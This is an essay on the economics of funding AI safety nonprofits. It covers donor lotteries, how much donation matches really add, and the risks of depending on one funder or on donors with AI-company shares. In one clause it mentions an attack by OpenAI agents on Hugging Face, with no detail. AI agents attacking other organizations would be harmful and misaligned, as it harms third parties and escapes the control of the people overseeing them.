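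Lottery pools are far smaller than the largest grants. The $70 million that Coefficient's grantmakers recommended for Redwood Research over two years comes to about $96,000 a day, so the whole 2025 pool would cover about two days of that funding. The gap was already large in March 2017, two months after the first draw, when Good Ventures gave OpenAI $30 million, more than 650 times the size of that draw's pool. Lotteries have only ever been useful for finding projects that large funders overlook or don't have the capacity to review.

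In AI safety, those projects mostly need more than the $20,000 that BlueDot will give quickly but less than the $200,000 that Longview usually looks for. The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund's regrantors and grantmaking.ai now make grants in that range, and none of them existed in its present form when Telleen-Lawton was looking. A lottery winner without contacts in the field would probably see many projects that these funders had already turned down. A winner who knows the field could do better, but needs a lottery less, because regranting programs will give such a person a budget without one. Lottery money also can't go to political candidates, which rules out some of the gifts that large donors are least able to replace.

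A pool could still get a small donor past a funder's minimum. Ten friends with $10,000 each could reach the $100,000 that Lightcone Commons suggests, or Manifund's $50,000. They wouldn't need a professional operator. Shulman suggested that friends draw a winner among themselves and rely on the honor system. Each could then pay their own $10,000 wherever the winner directs. They should agree beforehand on a date by which the winner must decide.

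## Donation matching and leverage claims

A charity with a matching campaign promises that a larger donor will add a dollar, or sometimes two or three, for every dollar other people give. If the promise held in full, a small donor could do more with a matched gift than by entering a donor lottery or searching for neglected projects. How much a match adds depends mostly on what the larger donor would do with unclaimed matching money.

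### Where the unclaimed money goes

In *Donation Matching* (2013), Jeff Kaufman offered to match gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation, up to $2,000 per donor and $20,000 in total. Two readers took up the offer within four days, and he sent $400. He called the offer a "donor illusion" because he said he would give any money left over at the end of the year to the same foundation, so his readers could not change how much he gave.

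Other matchers would send the unclaimed money to a different charity, keep it, or spend it on something unrelated. Let *p* be the chance that the matching dollar would not otherwise reach the charity. Let *r* be the good that dollar would do in its other use, as a share of the good it does at the charity. With a one-for-one match, a donated dollar is worth

1 + *p* × (1 − *r*)

times as much as the same dollar without a match. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the charity would otherwise miss out on the matching dollar, which would do 80% as much good elsewhere. The "doubled" dollar is then worth 1.06.

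| Where an unclaimed dollar goes | *p* | *r* | Value of a "doubled" dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same charity | 0 | | 1.00 |
| Another charity, 80% as good | 1 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| Back to the donor, who later gives half of it to such a charity | 1 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| A party | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Most matches also have a cap, which lowers *p*. If other people's gifts would have used up the whole match, another dollar brings in no extra matching money. So *p* can't be higher than the chance that the campaign falls short of the cap. A *p* of 30% could come from a 50% chance of falling short and a 60% chance that the matcher would then withhold the unused money.

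If the matcher pays *m* dollars for each dollar, the formula becomes 1 + *m* × *p* × (1 − *r*). If a donor thinks the matcher's other grants are better than the charity, *r* is above 1 and the match reduces the value of the gift.

### GiveWell's criticism and the replies

GiveWell's *Why you shouldn't let “donation matching” affect your giving* (December 2011) explains why the charity evaluator did not offer matches even though it expected them to raise more money. Several donors were planning six-figure gifts to its top charities and would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. These donors were going to give anyway, so GiveWell thought it would be dishonest to tell other donors that their gifts would be doubled. It considered looking for someone who would give only if others did, but everyone it could think of would have given regardless.

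GiveWell called this kind of offer illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm. It also described two kinds of genuine matching. In coordination matching, a charity needs a fixed sum for a specific purpose, and a funder pays part of it only if the charity can raise the rest. In influence matching, a funder gives only if other people do, because it wants to steer them toward its favorite charity.

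Coordination matches make poor advertisements. If a funder offers $100,000 on condition that the charity raises the other $900,000, every $9 from the public brings in $1, and only if the campaign succeeds. One commenter noted that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter works roughly this way, collecting no money until a project reaches its goal, and that some charities imitate Kickstarter by announcing a goal with no specific purpose and keeping whatever they raise.

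GiveWell worried that influence matching could pull donors away from better charities, and that donors who respond to it encourage other funders to put conditions on gifts they would have made anyway. Suppose a donor believes that charity A does half as much good per dollar as charity B, and a funder offers to give A $2 for every $1 the donor gives it. If the donor counts all $3, giving $1 to A seems to do 1.5 times as much good as giving it to B. But if the funder's $2 would otherwise have done 80% as much good as it does at A, giving the $1 to A does only 0.7 times as much good as giving it to B.

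Several readers objected. One compared influence matching to a supplier selling to a charity at half price, and saw nothing wrong with it because the funder pays for its influence. GiveWell agreed there was a short-term gain but thought the bad incentives might outweigh it. Another reader, who regularly set up matches himself, said he always gave more than he had planned when they succeeded. For donors like him, *p* is above zero even if they would have given something anyway.

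A donor to a matching fund at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, tried to make his offer as genuine as possible by saying he would spend any leftover money on partying. By the formula, this is the best possible match for other donors, because their gifts direct money to the charity that it would not otherwise get. The donor admitted that his offer felt a bit like extortion, and GiveWell agreed. If enough donors refused to respond to such threats, nobody would have a reason to make them, and the money would go to the charity without conditions.

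A fundraiser at a public radio station replied that on-air matches increased donations and that some listeners waited for one before giving. The fundraiser said that ending them would cost the station money, and that explaining why would make past donors feel duped. GiveWell sympathized with charities that depended on matches for income, but would not run an illusory match itself.

GiveWell began offering matches in 2020. According to *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), it tried to make them genuine by approaching donors who wanted to widen its reach, asking them for an additional gift that year, and looking at how much they had given before. Kaufman was still disappointed. GiveWell's checks can show that a donor would not otherwise have given more that year, but they can't easily rule out that the donor will give less the next year.

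In *Participating in Donation Matching*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kaufman defends a match as a way to invite others to join in, arguing that most people don't care whether the money would have gone to charity anyway. He thinks organizers should be honest if somebody asks. This is a reasonable defense of a match among friends, but not of a campaign whose main argument is that gifts will be doubled.

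*The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* recommends taking a match seriously only if it applies to every charity. A funder who matches gifts to one charity probably likes that charity already, whereas an employer who matches gifts to any charity has no such preference and lets the employee decide where the money goes. One reader of GiveWell's post mentioned that Microsoft matched up to $12,000 a year for each employee. A commenter in *How to count matched donations for GWWC pledge* similarly guesses that most matches offered by charities are not genuine but that there is a stronger case for employers' matches.

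In 2021, one Forum user estimated that small donors were using general matches from Facebook and the donation site Every.org to direct about $1 million a year to charities favored by effective altruists. The user thought this was one way for small donors to do more good per dollar than large ones.

Some matching offers are partly counterfactual. In the Big Give, a British campaign, a group of charities compete for a fixed pot of matching money. Together they will claim the whole pot, so a donor's dollar directs a matching dollar to the chosen charity but takes it from the others. The gain from the match is the difference in value between a dollar to the donor's charity and a dollar to the average competitor.

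### New money and moved money

A charity can raise more during a match without adding much to what people give overall. The radio listeners who waited for a match would have given at some point anyway, and so would many donors who moved their gifts from another charity. Suppose a nonprofit normally raises $60,000 in a month and raises $100,000 during a match. If $20,000 of the increase would otherwise have come later, and $15,000 would have gone to similar nonprofits, the match has brought only $5,000 of new money to the field.

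MIRI's 2025 fundraiser shows how hard it is to separate these effects. MIRI raised about 71% of its $1.8 million in public donations in the last seven days of December, and about a third on December 31. The match expired that night, but the American tax year also ended then, so some of the rush would probably have happened without a match. New donors outnumbered returning ones by 195 to 155 and gave 38% of the money, or about $685,000. Some of them may have come because of the match, but MIRI had also just published a bestselling book. New donors to MIRI also don't necessarily give more to AI safety in total.

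Another comparison comes from 2023, when Open Philanthropy offered the same match to two grantmaking funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. Based on recent months, EA Funds, which runs both, had predicted donations of about $120,000 a month for the Long-Term Future Fund and $67,000 for the Infrastructure Fund. By December 21, nearly five months into the match, the Long-Term Future Fund had raised at least $1.75 million, about three times the prediction, and the Infrastructure Fund had raised about $650,000, about twice the prediction.

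Both results are consistent with the match having raised donations. But the funds had also publicized their shortage of money, and December is a good month for fundraising. Both funds had the same match, so it can't explain why one beat its prediction by much more than the other, and other causes must have mattered a lot.

A nonprofit could measure the effect of a match by announcing it to a random half of its mailing list, much as the Florida experiment on seed money varied the amount already raised. It would need to follow both halves for at least a year to detect gifts that donors had only made earlier than they otherwise would have. To learn how much donors had cut their giving to other charities, it would have to ask them.

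### Tallinn's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs the largest matching program in AI safety. In its 2025 round, Jaan Tallinn made matching pledges worth $8.83 million to 29 organizations, out of $34.33 million in total recommendations, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Another $0.88 million that the fund had provisionally awarded before the round also depended on matching. The program continued in 2026.

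Each applicant proposes its own deadline and its own matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. The six pledges below are a selection.

| Organization | Pledge | Paid per outside dollar | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1.00 | $1,392,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $0.25 | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | $0.25 | $2,784,000 |
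| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | $0.25 | $2,000,000 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $26,000 | $1.00 | $26,000 |
| RAND's technology and security center | $22,000 | $1.00 | $22,000 |

The 29 organizations together would have to raise about $15.4 million from other sources to claim every pledge in full. Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, this money can come from individuals, foundations or companies, as long as it doesn't come directly or indirectly from the fund or from Tallinn. A gift can qualify even if the donor promised it before the match existed or has never heard of the match.

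A small donor can therefore release matching money only at an organization that would otherwise raise too little to claim its full match. RAND is a large research institute, so it very probably raised $22,000 without donors attracted by the match. FAR AI or the Centre for the Governance of AI could claim the whole pledge with a single grant from Coefficient Giving, unless they had asked the fund to exclude Coefficient's money. Applicants can exclude a regular large donor if they want to use the match to find new ones, and a donor could ask an organization whether it did.

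When an organization doesn't raise enough, the unclaimed money goes back to Tallinn, according to someone who works part time for the fund. Tallinn's budget is flexible, and he decides how much to give partly based on the quality of the applications, so the returned money doesn't automatically go to another grantee. He may not give it away until the next round or much later.

The same person guessed that MIRI would have received less from the fund if it hadn't asked for a match, but not much less. If so, most of the conditional money would otherwise have arrived as an ordinary grant. Once Tallinn had attached the condition, a donor's dollar could affect whether MIRI received that money, but only because he had put at risk money that MIRI would probably have had anyway. GiveWell's 2011 worry about funders turning unconditional gifts into conditional ones applies here, although the applicants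 chose the condition themselves.

### MIRI and Lightcone

MIRI told donors that it would receive the matching money only if they gave an equal amount by December 31, 2025. It put the match at $1.6 million, the sum of the pledge in the table and a $215,000 provisional award. In December, one observer noted that MIRI had raised about $273,000, projected a final total of $368,000, and feared that MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match.

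A donor who saw that projection had good reason to think that each dollar would bring in another. But donations rushed in at the end of the month and, by MIRI's final count, exceeded the match by about $200,000, so MIRI would have received the same matching money even if any one $1,000 gift had not been made.

As a group, though, the late donors made a difference. Without the $582,427 that arrived on December 31, MIRI would have raised about $1.22 million and lost about $380,000 of the match, or 65 cents for every dollar given that day. The margin may also have been smaller than the final count suggests. MIRI's January count was just over $1.6 million. It later added mailed checks and other money that arrived in 2026, but the fund's rules require donations to arrive by the deadline.

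Suppose a donor in mid-December thought MIRI had an even chance of falling short, and that a dollar returned to Tallinn would eventually do 80% as much good as a dollar at MIRI. Then the donor's dollar was worth 1.1. If 45% of the returned money would have come too late to matter, *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and the donor's dollar was worth 1.28.

The anonymous gift that completed MIRI's goal in January may have offset both the December donations and the match. If that donor would have filled whatever gap remained, each dollar given in December that released a matching dollar from Tallinn reduced the anonymous gift by $2, leaving MIRI no richer.

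Lightcone's match was less generous, but donors probably had more influence over how much it paid out. Tallinn offered 25 cents per dollar, up to $500,000, for gifts received by March 31, 2026. If the $1.457 million that Lightcone had raised by June includes all the eligible gifts, Tallinn paid at most about $364,000 and kept the rest. Each extra eligible dollar would then have brought in another 25 cents from him. With an *r* of 0.8, a dollar to Lightcone was worth 1.05, versus exactly 1 for a dollar to MIRI in hindsight.

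A small match can also have a threshold. The fund doesn't pay out less than $10,000 in matching money per quarter. Modeling Cooperation, which builds software for studying competition between AI developers, had a $26,000 match and told donors that it had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any of it. Shortly before the deadline, a $1,000 donation would release $10,000 in matching money if the group had already raised $9,000, but nothing if it had raised $2,000 and no other donors were in sight. A donor to such a campaign should ask for the current total, and could offer to cover any shortfall on the last day.

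### Open Philanthropy's match for two funds

Open Philanthropy's 2023 match paid $2 for every $1 that others gave to the Long-Term Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It ran for six months and replaced the fixed grants that both funds had come to depend on. Open Philanthropy excluded gifts from other very large donors, so one foundation couldn't claim the whole match as it could under Tallinn's rules.

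Claire Zabel, who managed the relevant grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in the EA Funds announcement that unclaimed matching money would probably go to other projects in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, which included AI safety. She also said that the match was not a strong endorsement. It was meant to give more weight to people outside Open Philanthropy who had evaluated the two funds and thought them worth supporting.

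The value of the match therefore depended on how the donor compared the Long-Term Future Fund with Open Philanthropy. The table shows what a "tripled" dollar was worth if it really released $2 in matching money.

| Donor's view of Open Philanthropy's other grants | *r* | Value of a "tripled" dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as the fund's | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% as good | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Equally good | 1 | 1.0 |
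| 20% better | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Donors used up the Long-Term Future Fund's match by December 21, more than a month before it was due to expire at the end of January. If one of them had not given, somebody else would probably have claimed the same $2 in matching funds a little later. Early donors therefore sped up Open Philanthropy's payments but probably didn't increase them.

At that point, the Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and the person in charge of the funds' public communications expected it not to claim the full amount. If so, each further dollar donated to it would release $2 that Open Philanthropy would otherwise spend elsewhere. The same person suggested that donors who liked both funds about equally, and preferred them to Open Philanthropy's other grants, should give to the Infrastructure Fund.

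### Anthropic's match for its employees

Anthropic's match is much larger than the others. The earlier estimates imply that it adds an average of 2.3 shares for each share an employee donates. Unclaimed matching shares presumably stay with the company, so their value belongs to its shareholders.

Most of those shareholders would not have given the money to charity, so *r* is low. It isn't zero, because the co-founders have pledged shares worth about 7% of the company and the Public Benefit Fund holds another 5%. If the pledges hold, about 12 cents of every dollar the match costs shareholders would have gone to charity anyway. An employee's donated dollar is then worth about 1 + 2.3 × 0.88, or 3.0, rather than the 3.3 from a simple count. It is worth slightly more to an employee who cares only about AI safety, since much of the founders' giving may go to other causes.

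This works only if the employee can choose where the matching shares go and would not have received them otherwise. An employee who has already met the conditions gains nothing more from the match by giving the same shares sooner. But for most employees, the match is probably a much better offer than any a nonprofit could advertise.

### "Each dollar unlocks three"

Charities make similar claims without a formal match. GiveWell (2011) describes one from the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, the deworming charity. World Vision had donated the more expensive of the drugs the initiative used, so new donations could pay for delivery alone. The initiative concluded that the new donations were "leveraged."

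Suppose each dollar spent on delivery puts $3 of donated drugs to use. If the drugs would otherwise expire, that dollar does as much good as $4. If someone else would have paid for the delivery, it does no more good than an ordinary dollar. If World Vision would have sent the drugs to a program 80% as good, the delivery dollar is worth $1.60. If there was only a 30% chance of that, and a 70% chance that the drugs would have reached the same program anyway, it is worth $1.18 on average. The calculations are the same for a three-for-one match.

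Leverage can also have drawbacks. The Against Malaria Foundation buys bed nets on condition that its partners pay to ship and distribute them, so a dollar for nets draws in money from other organizations. A GiveWell staff member said in a comment on GiveWell's 2011 post that this probably moved money toward better projects. But the partners had to find somebody to pay for the distribution, which may be partly why the foundation had struggled to get its nets delivered.

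Donors and funders often count the same money more than once. MIRI's matched total, for example, includes employers' matching gifts. Suppose an employee gives $1,000, the employer adds $1,000, and Tallinn matches both with $2,000, so that MIRI receives $4,000. The employee and the employer can each say that their $1,000 brought in $4,000, and Tallinn can say that his $2,000 did, so together they can claim $12,000.

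The Survival and Flourishing Fund builds a leverage claim into its algorithm. The algorithm estimates how much good a grant would do with and without the outside donations needed to claim the match, and uses the ratio to raise the applicant's score. If each dollar did the same amount of good and the organization claimed the whole match, the score would double with a one-for-one match and increase fivefold if the fund gave 25 cents per outside dollar. The fund lowers the increase if it expects the applicant to claim only part of the match. Its description of the algorithm doesn't mention a discount for outside gifts that would have been made anyway, though the fund's rules allow such gifts to count.

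The result favors organizations that already expect a lot of outside money, since they can ask for a low rate and still claim the full pledge. MIRI thanks the fund for amplifying every contribution and presents the pledge as a result of the public's donations, but the fund counts those donations as a result of its pledge.

Two funders can both be right that a project depended on them. Suppose a project needs $400,000 and would do 1.5 units of good per dollar, while either funder's money would do 1 unit per dollar elsewhere. One funder offers $100,000 and the other $300,000, and neither can cover the other's share.

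| | Smaller funder | Larger funder |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Good done by the project | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Good the other funder's money would have done elsewhere | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Good the funder's own money would have done elsewhere | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Net gain from taking part | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Each funder is right to expect a gain of 200,000 units from joining the project, but the gains can't be added, because the project produces only 200,000 units more than the $400,000 would have produced elsewhere. If a third funder was ready to replace the smaller one, the smaller funder's gain also depends on what the third funder would otherwise have done with the $100,000. If the third funder's next-best grant is also worth 1 unit per dollar, the smaller funder adds nothing by joining the project.

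## Funder diversity and the independence of organizations

Nonprofits often want money from many sources even if the total stays the same. A group with many donors may survive when one of them leaves, feel freer to criticize them, and find support for ideas that a particular funder dislikes. The displacement formula leaves out these benefits. If they are real, a gift can do some good even when a large funder cuts its own grant by the full amount. Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety organizations got about 80% of their money from Good Ventures, so the benefits could matter a great deal in this field.

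### After FTX collapsed

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, the Future Fund's grantees lost the money it had promised them. Some also had to worry about money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover, or claw back, payments the company made before it failed.

*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center and $1.5 million for Cornell University among the fund's AI safety grants. The estate was still looking into such payments in October 2023, when it asked the court for a subpoena to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The center had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, and the estate wanted information about the payments and any contracts behind them. Although this was not a demand for repayment,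 a nonprofit in this position can't safely spend the money.

Lightcone is the best-documented case. Between repayments and legal fees, it lost roughly 65 cents of every dollar the Future Fund had given it.

Several other recipients did well. The Alignment Research Center incubated METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. Longview received $17.9 million from the Future Fund and now directs far more than that each year. Redwood Research also lost FTX as a donor, but it had the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. These are groups that people still write about, so they are weak evidence about the ones that closed. Their cases do suggest that having another large funder helped, since small donors could not have replaced sums this large.

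### A nonprofit with 80% of its money from one funder

Suppose a nonprofit spends $1 million a year, with $800,000 coming from one funder and $200,000 from other donors. It has $500,000 in reserve, enough for six months of spending. If the large funder leaves, the nonprofit still spends about $83,000 a month but takes in about $17,000, so the reserve lasts 7.5 months. In general, a six-month reserve lasts 6/*s* months, where *s* is the share of income lost.

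The table shows how long the money lasts for different outside shares, meaning the share of income that doesn't come from the large funder. In the last column, the nonprofit also has to return half of the funder's latest yearly grant.

| Outside share | Spending stays the same | Spending falls by 25% at once | Spending stays the same, with a clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 months | 8.6 months | 0.3 months |
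| 20% | 7.5 months | 10.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 33% | 9.0 months | 14.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 50% | 12.0 months | 24.0 months | 6.0 months |

If finding a new funder takes nine months, the nonprofit needs an outside share of about one-third to last that long. With only a 20% share, it could last almost 11 months by quickly cutting a quarter of its budget. A clawback is much harder to survive, because with legal fees like Lightcone's, the nonprofit with a 20% share would owe $520,000, more than its whole reserve.

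Reserves are a cheaper form of protection than new donors. Raising the outside share from 20% to 50% makes the reserve last 12 months instead of 7.5, but it takes an extra $300,000 from other donors every year. Adding $300,000 to the reserve once also makes it last 12 months. After that, the nonprofit with more outside donors still has an income of $500,000 a year, while the one with the larger reserve has $200,000. A large reserve may also lead the funder to give less while it is still around.

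One small gift does little to make an organization independent of its main funder. If one funder provides $800,000 of a $1 million annual budget and then leaves, $1,000 in the reserve replaces its grant for about 11 hours. Raising other donors' share of the budget from 20% to 33% takes 133 people giving $1,000 every year if the funder cuts its grant by the same amount. If the funder doesn't cut its grant, the budget grows and it takes 200 people, so displacement makes this particular goal easier to reach.

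The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a well-known group, raised about 22% of its planned 2026 spending from the public in its 2025 fundraiser. Few AI safety nonprofits have as many supporters.

### Donors who all own AI shares

A nonprofit can have ten donors and still lose them all at once if their money comes from the same source. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming dependent on the companies' own valuations.

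Several major AI safety donors have financial stakes in AI companies. Shapira, who evaluated grants for Jaan Tallinn's fund this year, writes in *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round, and is one of the company's largest shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tuna own Anthropic shares through a nonprofit. Together, these donors back about 71% of the AI safety money expected in 2026, and Anthropic's employees, whose wealth is also tied to an AI company, will add more.

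Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI crash within two years, as in Chen's post, and that a crash would end all giving by donors who own AI shares. Suppose also that each of a nonprofit's donors has a separate 10% chance of leaving for its own reasons.

| Funders, each giving an equal share | Chance of losing all income | Chance of losing at least half |
|---|---|---|
| One, with AI shares | 19% | 19% |
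| Four, all with AI shares | 10% | 15% |
| Three with AI shares, one without | 1% | 15% |
| Four, none with AI shares | 0.01% | 5% |

New donors from Anthropic would therefore give a nonprofit some protection against a funder that changes its mind, as Good Ventures did in 2024, but none against a crash. A single donor with unrelated wealth makes total loss ten times less likely. Someone who gives $1,000 can't have that effect alone, but a few hundred teachers, doctors and lawyers together might.

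The assumption that a crash ends all giving is too strong for Moskovitz and Tuna. Forbes India estimated in late 2025 that Moskovitz had a personal fortune of $11 billion and that Good Ventures held about $10 billion more. The couple's Anthropic stake was then worth around $500 million. If Anthropic's value at the time was no higher than the $380 billion of its next funding round, the stake was at least 0.13% of the company, or about $2 billion at the listing price. Forbes later estimated it at up to 0.8%, or $12 billion. If the whole stake became worthless and everything else fell by a third, the couple would still have about $14 billion, enough to keep giving for many years.

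Anthropic's early investors would also still have large gains after a steep drop in its value. Anthropic was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. After an 80% drop from $1.5 trillion it would be worth $300 billion, 15 times its 2024 value. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's newer employees have less protection against a comparable drop.

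Smaller drops are more likely, and they would also shrink donations. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest listings ever, in which more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. When Anthropic began trading, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had already fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

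How much a diverse donor base protects a nonprofit also depends on the kind of crash. Chen mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic in favor of a rival's chatbot. That would ruin donors at Anthropic and might enrich donors elsewhere, so a nonprofit with donors at several AI companies would be safer than one with donors only at Anthropic. But the Anthropic employees one commenter had talked to seemed to think that an AI slowdown would pull down the whole economy. If they are right, even donors with no AI shares would have less to give.

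### Ties between funders and AI companies

Many AI safety groups exist partly to check on AI companies, so it matters whether their funders would object to criticism of those companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved the stake to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to philanthropy, and to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. The couple own no part of OpenAI, although Good Ventures made it a large grant in 2017.

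Because of the transfer, the couple can't profit personally from Anthropic's success, but their foundation will have more to give away if the shares rise.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the latest revision of the company's safety policy. Transformer reports that the policy recommends outside reviews of safety claims by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. Gifts from employees aren't company money, but a reviewer that depends on them has a reason to stay on good terms with the people whose work it reviews.

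The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, because it controls OpenAI. A nonprofit that took the foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would be evaluating its funder's own company. 80,000 Hours (2026) notes that Paul Christiano, who has warned about AI risk for years, sits on the foundation's board. His presence may make the foundation more tolerant of critics, but the foundation has made too few AI safety grants to tell.

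All of these ties are on the public record, but the evidence that they have influenced anyone is much weaker. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient has turned down many groups for other reasons, including political risk, so a refusal alone doesn't show that she is right. Others predict that donors from the AI industry will avoid groups that want to stop it. This is plausible but hard to test yet, because most of the Anthropic money hasn't arrived.

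Some evidence points the other way. According to Transformer, MIRI and PauseAI are both unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic's stock, yet MIRI has received large sums from both Moskovitz and Tallinn. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, but Transformer still published Elmore's accusation and a long account of Coefficient's links to Anthropic. It has also criticized a group that Anthropic funds.

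These examples can't rule out self-censorship. An employee may drop a paragraph criticizing Anthropic without telling anyone, and the funder may never have wanted it dropped. Researchers could look for indirect signs, for example by comparing how harshly evaluators with and without Moskovitz's money judge the same Anthropic model.

Having more donors probably makes it easier for a nonprofit to speak up, but only if it could survive the reaction. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of making the nonprofit in the earlier example lose its main funder. If outside donors provide 20% of its income, the expected loss is 4% of income, and if they provide 50%, it is 2.5%. The director probably cares less about that difference than about whether the nonprofit would have 7.5 months or a year to recover. The outside donors must also be willing to tolerate the criticism, so donations from Anthropic employees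 offer less protection when the report is about Anthropic.

A company can put pressure on an evaluator through access as well as money. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but they let it use their models extensively for free, and an eight-week agreement in September 2026 gave it access to Anthropic's employees and internal transcripts. Anthropic could decline to renew an agreement like that no matter how many donors METR has.

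### Attacks on organizations through their funders

Critics of AI safety groups often attack their funding. In September 2026, newsletter writer Kevin Bass claimed in a post that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR and so compromise its reviews of Anthropic. The post drew nearly 5 million views, and Bass asked Congress to investigate. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claims without checking them. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his and his wife's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. According to METR's policy, it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company.

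A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the student paper The Stanford Review, went further. It claims that effective altruists planned a campaign to win public support for a government slowdown of AI, using events such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. It documents many connections, including shared employers, forum accounts, former partners and grants, but gives no example of a funder telling a grantee what to write or do. People who worry about AI would probably know one another and respond to the same events even without a plan.

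Coefficient has also been attacked for grants unrelated to AI. Fox News reported in 2026 that Open Philanthropy had given about $130 million for criminal justice reform, mostly to progressive groups, some of which wanted to defund the police. Coefficient answered that it stopped making such grants in 2021. It also said that the program had funded the organizer of the conservative conference CPAC, and noted that the reforms of that period included a bipartisan law signed by President Trump. An AI policy group that gets most of its money from Coefficient may have to explain these grants to a Republican senator.

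Small donors probably wouldn't weaken such attacks much, because critics who are looking for a network treat extra donors from the same community as more members of it. The Stanford Review names four large donors to Redwood (Coefficient, the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute) but treats them all as effective altruist money. It also uses individual gifts as evidence, citing a donation from one organizer of an open letter to a political committee that Anthropic helps fund.

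METR would also need a very large number of small donors. If large funders provided all of the $71 million it announced, other donors would have to give $35.5 million to provide a third of the total, about 20 times what the public gave MIRI in its 2025 campaign.

A broad donor base should help more with people who are undecided. A think tank that can show a legislator that no funder provides more than a quarter of its budget has a good answer to the charge that it speaks for Moskovitz. But this works only if the public can see who the donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, while Anthropic was its only publicly disclosed donor.

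### Many donors, few judges

Many funders can also correct one another's mistakes about which projects are good, if they judge for themselves. The table extends the earlier example, in which a funder reads 1,000 applications and 300 are good, to a case where a project needs approval from only one of three such funders.

| | One funder, or three with the same adviser | Three independent funders |
|---|---|---|
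| Good projects funded | 240 | 298 |
| Poor projects funded | 70 | 190 |
| Poor projects as a share of all funded | 23% | 39% |

The three independent funders find 58 more good projects, but they also back 120 more poor ones. If all projects cost the same and a dollar is worth 3 in a good project, 0.5 in a poor one and 1 in its alternative use, the gain from the good projects (116 units) outweighs the loss from the poor ones (60). If the poor projects are instead harmful, worth −1 per dollar, the loss is 240 and the extra funders make things worse. This is the unilateralist's curse again, the main way that more funders can loosen standards.

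Manifold and Lightcone both benefited from funder diversity, since each found money after other funders had turned it down. But the number of donors can grow much faster than the number of people who choose grants. Coefficient invites other donors to join its funds, and Transformer expects Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project to receive and direct money from Anthropic's employees as well. If 500 new donors follow the advice of these four organizations, they add at most two new opinions about what to fund, because the field already had the other two.

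Donors who decide for themselves where to give add more to the independence of organizations than you would expect from the amount they give. The risk they add is greatest in areas like lobbying, where one bad project can hurt other projects.

### What more funders cost

Each funder takes up some of a nonprofit's time. If an application takes 20 hours and a yearly report takes 10, a nonprofit with one funder spends 30 hours a year on paperwork, and a nonprofit with ten spends 300, about 15% of one employee's time. Independence may be worth that much time to a nonprofit with 13 employees, but not to one with two. The burden is often greater than this because the work falls on the director, who has to learn what each funder wants and may start to shape projects around it.

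A longer list of funders is also more likely to include an embarrassing one. If each funder has a 2% chance of a serious scandal, a nonprofit with ten funders has an 18% chance of being caught up in at least one. Four years after FTX collapsed, the Stanford Review mentioned the Future Fund's gifts to Longview and Redwood. Clawbacks are a separate danger that depends on how the donor got the money. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the company later failed.

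Small donors can avoid imposing most of these burdens. Someone who gives $1,000 a year without restrictions, and asks for no report or phone call, takes up almost none of the director's time. If the donor also promises to keep giving for three years, the nonprofit can count on the money when it works out how many staff it could keep if it lost its main funder.
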